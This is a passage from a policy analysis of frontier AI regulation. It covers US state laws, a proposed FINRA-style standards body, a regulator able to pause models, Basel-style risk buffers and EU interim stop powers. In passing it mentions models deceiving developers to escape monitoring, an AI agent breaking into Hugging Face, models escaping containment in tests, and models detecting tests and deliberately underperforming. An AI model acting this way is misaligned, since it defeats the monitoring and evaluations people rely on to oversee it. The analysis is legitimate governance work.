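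The difference in deadlines is the easiest to see, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's 72 hours as a marked departure from California's law. California's and Illinois's deadlines differ except in an emergency, when both states give a developer 24 hours to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

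The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline, because a 72-hour deadline applies only to events that meet the definition. In California, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. These limits explain how an AI agent could break into Hugging Face without clearly triggering a report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, used the same definition.

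California legislators deliberately narrowed the definition. Late changes to SB 53 limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes, but would need 11 days to earn enough to pay the EU's maximum fine. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes that only the Attorney General can recover California's fine, by going to court. New York's higher maximum for repeat violations, reported in eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, equals less than an hour and a half of the same developer's revenue.

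New York has done more to create a regulator. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, the state's new office will administer the law and enforce parts of it. The office can also write rules, so it could adjust some requirements without a new statute.

Illinois has gone furthest on outside checks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the other two laws have no equivalent to its mandatory annual audit. Under the May amendment, auditors would see unredacted documents and could have no financial interest in the developer. The developer would pay them, but the payment could not depend on the result. However, the auditors would check whether the developer had met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could follow it and pass.

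The three states' laws resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation but omit its most important step, because none requires the state to approve a developer's framework before the developer releases a model. None lets the state order a dangerous model off the market either, so the laws provide the lower levels of an enforcement pyramid and a modest fine, but no top sanction.

This modesty has a reasonable defence. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published frameworks, despite federal opposition to state regulation. Published promises also give regulators something to enforce. Under SB 53, a developer that skips a test its framework requires has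 broken the law. This closes part of the gap that leaves a British whistleblower with no breach to report. But each company still decides how much to promise, and the prospect of fines for broken promises gives it a reason to promise less.

### An industry body under state supervision

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body led by the United States. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

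The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* sets out a plan for developers to submit new models, up to 30 days before release, to a body that would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

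The heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Microsoft (Satya Nadella) and SpaceX (Elon Musk) all praised the idea. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. But the industry is not united. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

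In its voluntary stage, the new body would do much the same job as Britain's AI Security Institute. The compulsory stage would be a much bigger change. Thirty days is nearly half the recent average gap between releases of OpenAI's flagship models, so developers would have to plan their releases around the tests. If developers also had to pass the tests, this would amount to licensing.

Ramzanali and Lenhart object that the comparison with FINRA leaves out the law and government oversight that FINRA depends on. FINRA builds on nearly a century of securities law, and it enforces statutes passed by Congress as well as the industry's own standards. The SEC oversees and approves its work, and federal courts have tied its legitimacy to that supervision. Frontier AI in the United States has no comparable federal statute or agency. If the new body found a model dangerous, it might be able to expel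 a developer that released the model anyway, but no law would stop the release.

Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid for whole industries depends on the same state backing. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, is even more doubtful. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote its view that there is "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC's backing.

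Funding is another problem. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding with the fees that credit-rating agencies took, before the 2008 financial crisis, from the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA has more public governors than industry ones, but critics worry that the public governors' interests can come to align with the industry's. The Council would use only non-industry money to write the standards and let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. That would protect the standards from industry influence but would still require public money.

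The body would also have early access to every frontier model, which would make it an attractive target for spies. The same risk applies to any organisation, public or private, that tests models for several developers. That is a good reason to limit their number, and it counts against leaving 50 US states or 27 EU members to build their own.

### A regulator that could pause or ban models

Both British committees favour a new regulator able to pause or ban AI models. In the United States, Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a broader expert agency to cover competition and data protection as well as safety testing.

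A British regulator of this kind could close most of the gaps. It could define unacceptable risks, require developers to produce evidence of safety, and see a model before its release. It could also block an open-weight release before the first download. Its staff would understand the test results and, unlike AISI's staff, have the power to act on them.

A British ban would stop a foreign developer from selling a model in Britain, but not from training it abroad. The developer could also decide that Britain was too small a market to justify the work of complying, as the Business Secretary fears. The more closely British tests matched those in the EU or the United States, the less likely that would be, because the developer would not have to repeat most of the work for Britain.

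The financial cost would be small. Employing 160 people, the number recommended for the EU, at £200,000 each including equipment and overheads would cost £32 million a year. That is about three times what the government gave existing regulators for AI skills, but 0.16 per cent of the income of a developer with annual revenue of £20 billion. Developers could pay it themselves. New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its disclosure rules, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Hiring enough skilled testers would be harder than paying for them. Testing a model properly also takes a lot of computing power, which could cost more than the staff.

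Regulatory capture is a more serious objection. A regulator overseeing only five or six companies would depend on them for information, and its staff would know that those companies were their most likely next employers. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests a waiting period before officials can join AI companies, public records of private meetings, and enough in-house experts to check what companies claim. These measures would help, but a long waiting period would also deter some of the people the regulator most needs.

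Mehta also takes seriously the opposite danger, that a government could misuse the regulator. Officials could demand secret access for the intelligence services, or punish a developer that is out of political favour. Some observers suspected such punishment when the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline. Mehta's remedies include legal limits on how officials may use the information, a right to challenge decisions in court, and an expiry date on the regulator's powers, so that they lapse unless legislators renew them.

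Duplication would be easier to avoid. The new regulator could decide whether a model was safe to release, and sector regulators could continue to decide whether a bank or hospital had used it properly. If the loan assistant from earlier rejected applicants unfairly, the financial regulator would still deal with the bank and could ask the AI regulator to test the underlying model. In some cases it would be unclear which regulator was responsible, so this design needs a coordinating body too.

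Slower innovation is the hardest drawback to estimate. Delaying a useful model hurts patients and businesses as well as its developer, and large companies can comply more easily than new rivals. Mehta would tie the strictest duties to a developer's size and its models' capability, and leave small and open-source projects mostly alone. That would protect start-ups, but it could leave one that builds something dangerous with few duties. Any of the four designs would work better with rules that force a regulator to act and the power to stop a model during an investigation.

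### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger prevents a cautious official from putting off the decision. But the measurement it relies on may miss the danger, as the capital ratio in prompt corrective action did at Silicon Valley Bank.

The crudest measure is the computing power used to train a model. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer can calculate this figure before training starts, and an inspector could check it against the developer's records. But it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and a developer could stay below the threshold by stopping just short of it or by finding a more efficient training method. SB 53 counts later rounds of training towards the total, so developers can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. It also requires a state department to review the definition every year.

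Testing a model's abilities directly is more relevant. A regulator could, for example, require strong safeguards before release if a model broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in more than half of its attempts. Escalating thresholds at 25, 50 and 75 per cent would have given no warning, because the success rate jumped from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 per cent of completed runs with GPT-6 Astra. The regulator would have to run the test before release, or the rule would take effect too late.

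Mehta proposes a more elaborate scheme for models that developers use internally, which are among the least regulated at present. It is based on the Basel III rules that make banks with riskier assets hold more capital. Instead of capital, developers would have to provide "buffers" such as more testing, tighter network isolation or slower deployment, and three scores would determine how much of a buffer each developer needs.

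The first score, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry.

Suppose a developer is testing a very autonomous model in a sealed environment, with C at 100, A at 0.9 and R at 0.01. Its score is 0.9. If the model gets out and R rises to 0.5, the score becomes 45, so the developer would have been reassured by a low score right up to the escape. Roughly this happened in the summer's test incidents, where developers believed their models were contained. Mehta recognises the problem and would set a minimum R for very capable models. With a minimum of 0.1, the sealed model would score 9, which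 is better but still far below 45.

Measuring autonomy against the industry's leader also misses advances that all developers share. If every developer's models became twice as autonomous in a year, their A scores would stay the same, and the formula would register no extra danger. Mehta partly makes up for this with an index of how fast the whole industry is advancing, which also uses results from standard tests. When the index rose sharply, the regulator would have to decide publicly whether to demand larger buffers.

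The second score counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. It scales each hour by the tester's independence and access, from 0.2 for someone who can only send the model questions to 1 for someone with the model's weights. A thousand hours by fully independent outsiders with the lowest access would count as 200, or as 1,000 if the developer gave them the weights. The developer would therefore have a good reason to give outsiders more access. It could still inflate the total by having testers repeat old attacks, so Mehta would discount duplicated work.

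The third score measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure from testers. It is probably the easiest score to game. A developer could train the model on questions like those in the test, and Mehta cites research in which models detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse on tests of ability. A regulator would need to keep its questions secret and change them often.

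Banks have for years gamed their own risk calculations in a similar way, by choosing favourable assumptions. The latest Basel rules limit the benefit. If the standard formula gives a bank's risk-weighted assets as 100 and its own model gives 50, the bank has to use at least 72.5. Mehta wants AI developers to publish their own score beside one calculated from standard tables, so that auditors can see the difference. Mehta would also punish serious misreporting.

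A developer should be able to challenge a trigger in court, as Mehta proposes for decisions to escalate. The dispute would mostly be about whether the regulator had measured correctly, which is a narrower question than whether a penalty was fair. Triggers could also help outsiders hold the regulator to account. If a published test showed that a model had crossed the threshold and the regulator did nothing, a campaign group could ask a court to order the regulator to act, provided the law gave the group that right.

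Mehta's paper contains no experiments, and it lists where the comparison with banks fails. Nobody can audit a model's abilities the way they can audit a balance sheet, and no central bank can step in if the buffers prove too small. Mehta concedes that precise-looking scores could give false assurance and would test them first in a voluntary pilot. That seems right for the combined scores, but a simple rule based on one well-understood test, or on a deadline like the one American bank examiners now have for uncorrected findings, could start sooner.

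### Interim stop powers

No trigger can catch a danger that nobody thought to measure. For that, a regulator needs interim measures like those in competition law.

The Commission's rules of procedure for the AI Act let it keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the matter is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The rules came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

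The test has no numerical threshold, so officials have to use their judgement. It is close to the test behind the WhatsApp order, which took 187 days, but a dangerous model would call for a decision within hours or days. Requiring an apparent breach could also prevent officials from acting, because a developer might do every assessment the law requires and still release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had found. A stop power aimed at safety would work better if it depended on the danger rather than on the developer's fault.

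A developer could challenge an interim order in the EU's courts, plausibly arguing that the Commission had given itself a power that legislators never granted. Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures, and the Act lets the Commission write detailed arrangements only for evaluations and fines. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict or withdraw a model. Britain could avoid this argument by writing the power into statute.

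Weak evidence can justify a short stop to a model when the possible harm is much larger than the cost of stopping it. Suppose a stop costs users and the developer £10 million a day, and the harm, if the danger is real, would be £500 million a day. Stopping the model is then worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 2 per cent. But about 49 in 50 stops at that threshold would turn out to be unnecessary, so an order should expire quickly, perhaps after 14 days, unless the regulator can persuade a judge with better evidence. The order should also come with written reasons, which the Commerce Department never published for Fable 5.

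Developers could evade a stop order by releasing a nearly identical model under another name, or by making a small concession that forces officials to begin again, as Meta did with its fee for WhatsApp. An order that covered the dangerous ability in all of a developer's models would prevent evasion by renaming and discourage small concessions. The worst case is a developer that hears of an investigation and publishes the model's weights before the order arrives. A stop power would need to come with a duty to notify the regulator well before any open-weight release, and with penalties large enough to deter developers from breaking that duty.
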